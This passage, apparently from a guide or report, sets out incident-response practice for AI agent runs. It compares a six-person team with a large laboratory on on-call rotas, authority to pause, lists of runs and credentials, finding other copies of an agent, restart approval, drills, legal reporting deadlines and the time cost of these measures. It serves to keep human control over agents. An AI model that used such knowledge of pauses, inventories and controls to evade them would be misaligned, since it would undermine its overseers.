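2. One person is always on call, and a page makes their phone ring. With three people on each side, London can cover 08:00 to 20:00 UTC and California the other 12 hours, which are noon to midnight there in winter. Each person is on call every third week.
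3. A shared list shows every run's owner, its number of agents, the machines it uses and the credentials the team has given it.
4. A single page contains the severity triggers, everyone's phone number, the duties of a commander and the opening steps: pause, save the records, block restarts, revoke credentials, find other copies.
5. A backup phone group includes all six people and works without a company log-in.
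6. Two people agree to a restart in writing, and neither of them owns the run.
7. The team practises for an hour every three months, using its real tools and an invented transcript.

If the team has time for only one of these practices, it should probably be the permission to pause. It lets people stop an agent without finding someone else first, so it works even if no messages get through. The list of runs comes next, because people can't pause agents they don't know about.

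The drill should include a surprise, such as a commander who stops answering halfway through, so that the team doesn't practise only the case in which everyone is available and helpful. It should also start with an ambiguous transcript rather than an announcement that something is wrong, because people also need to practise deciding whether to report.

### What a large laboratory adds

Unlike people in a laboratory of a thousand, members of a six-person team can know roughly what all their colleagues are running. The small team also has fewer copies of each model and fewer outsiders to inform.

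| Need | Team of six | Large laboratory |
|---|---|---|
| Someone to answer an alarm | One person on call | Separate responders for research, safety and security, each with a deputy |
| Command | Whoever answers | A group of trained commanders who do no technical work during an incident |
| Authority to pause | Everyone | The run's owner and the on-call responders, with automatic stops for the clearest triggers |
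| Finding every copy | A shared list | An inventory that software keeps current, with tools to stop a whole family of models |
| Concerns about managers | A named person outside the team | An anonymous channel with a route to the board |
| Contact with outsiders | The team's leader | A liaison with a lawyer and a list of deadlines |

The laboratory should limit who can pause a run, because if a thousand accounts can stop the company's largest training run, one stolen password could cause a great deal of disruption. It should also make sure that anyone can reach an on-call responder within minutes.

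According to Stelling and colleagues, Anthropic's framework commits the company to letting staff anonymously report breaches of its safety policy to the executive responsible for that policy, protecting them from retaliation, and creating a route to the board for reports about that executive. An anonymous channel like this is useful when a manager has dismissed a concern, but it is too slow for a run that needs to stop immediately.

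The liaison needs the list of reporting deadlines before an incident, because the rules differ by place. *Frontier Safety Policies for AI Emergency Preparedness in China* (Zhang, Kodama et al., 2026) describes several besides California's. New York's law sets a 72-hour deadline for reporting safety incidents. The European code of practice allows two days to report serious and irreversible disruption of critical infrastructure. China issued its own emergency guidelines in September 2025, with four levels of severity. A laboratory should check how each of these rules corresponds to its internal severity levels, since an event its engineers consider routine might still require a report.

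### Does formality slow research?

Researchers may object that rotas, lists and drills will make a small team bureaucratic. No published study appears to have measured this burden, but the hours can be roughly estimated. Suppose the six people start 20 runs a week between them and spend two minutes adding each to the list, which takes 32 hours over 48 working weeks. The drills take 24 hours, and writing the one-page guide and keeping it current might take eight. A false alarm every fortnight that occupies two people for an hour adds 48 hours.

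The total is 112 hours a year, or about 1% of the team's working time. If cleaning up after a breach would take all six people a 40-hour week, the protocol saves more time than it takes by preventing one breach every two years. These figures exclude idle hardware, damage to other companies, and the inconvenience of being on call, which is considerable for people who chose research partly to avoid it.

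Pauses should be tolerable if the team can resume quickly. Meta's training of Llama 3 was interrupted between eight and nine times a day and mostly recovered without anyone's help. A small team may not have such good recovery software, and an interrupted agent may lose its place in a long task. Making runs easy to resume would make both safety alarms and ordinary crashes less disruptive for that team.

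The objection is much stronger against rules that apply to every experiment. If researchers need approval before starting a run, they will try fewer ideas, and some will probably describe their experiments in whatever way gets them approved. Under the minimum version, a researcher whose run behaves normally only has to make the entry in the list.

Formality can also discourage reporting, because people will avoid declaring an incident if they then have to write a ten-page review. For any incident it closes within an hour, the team could require only a three-line note on what someone saw, what it turned out to be and what, if anything, will change. After a year, the team can compare these notes with the one-page guide and delete any step that nobody used in an incident or a drill.
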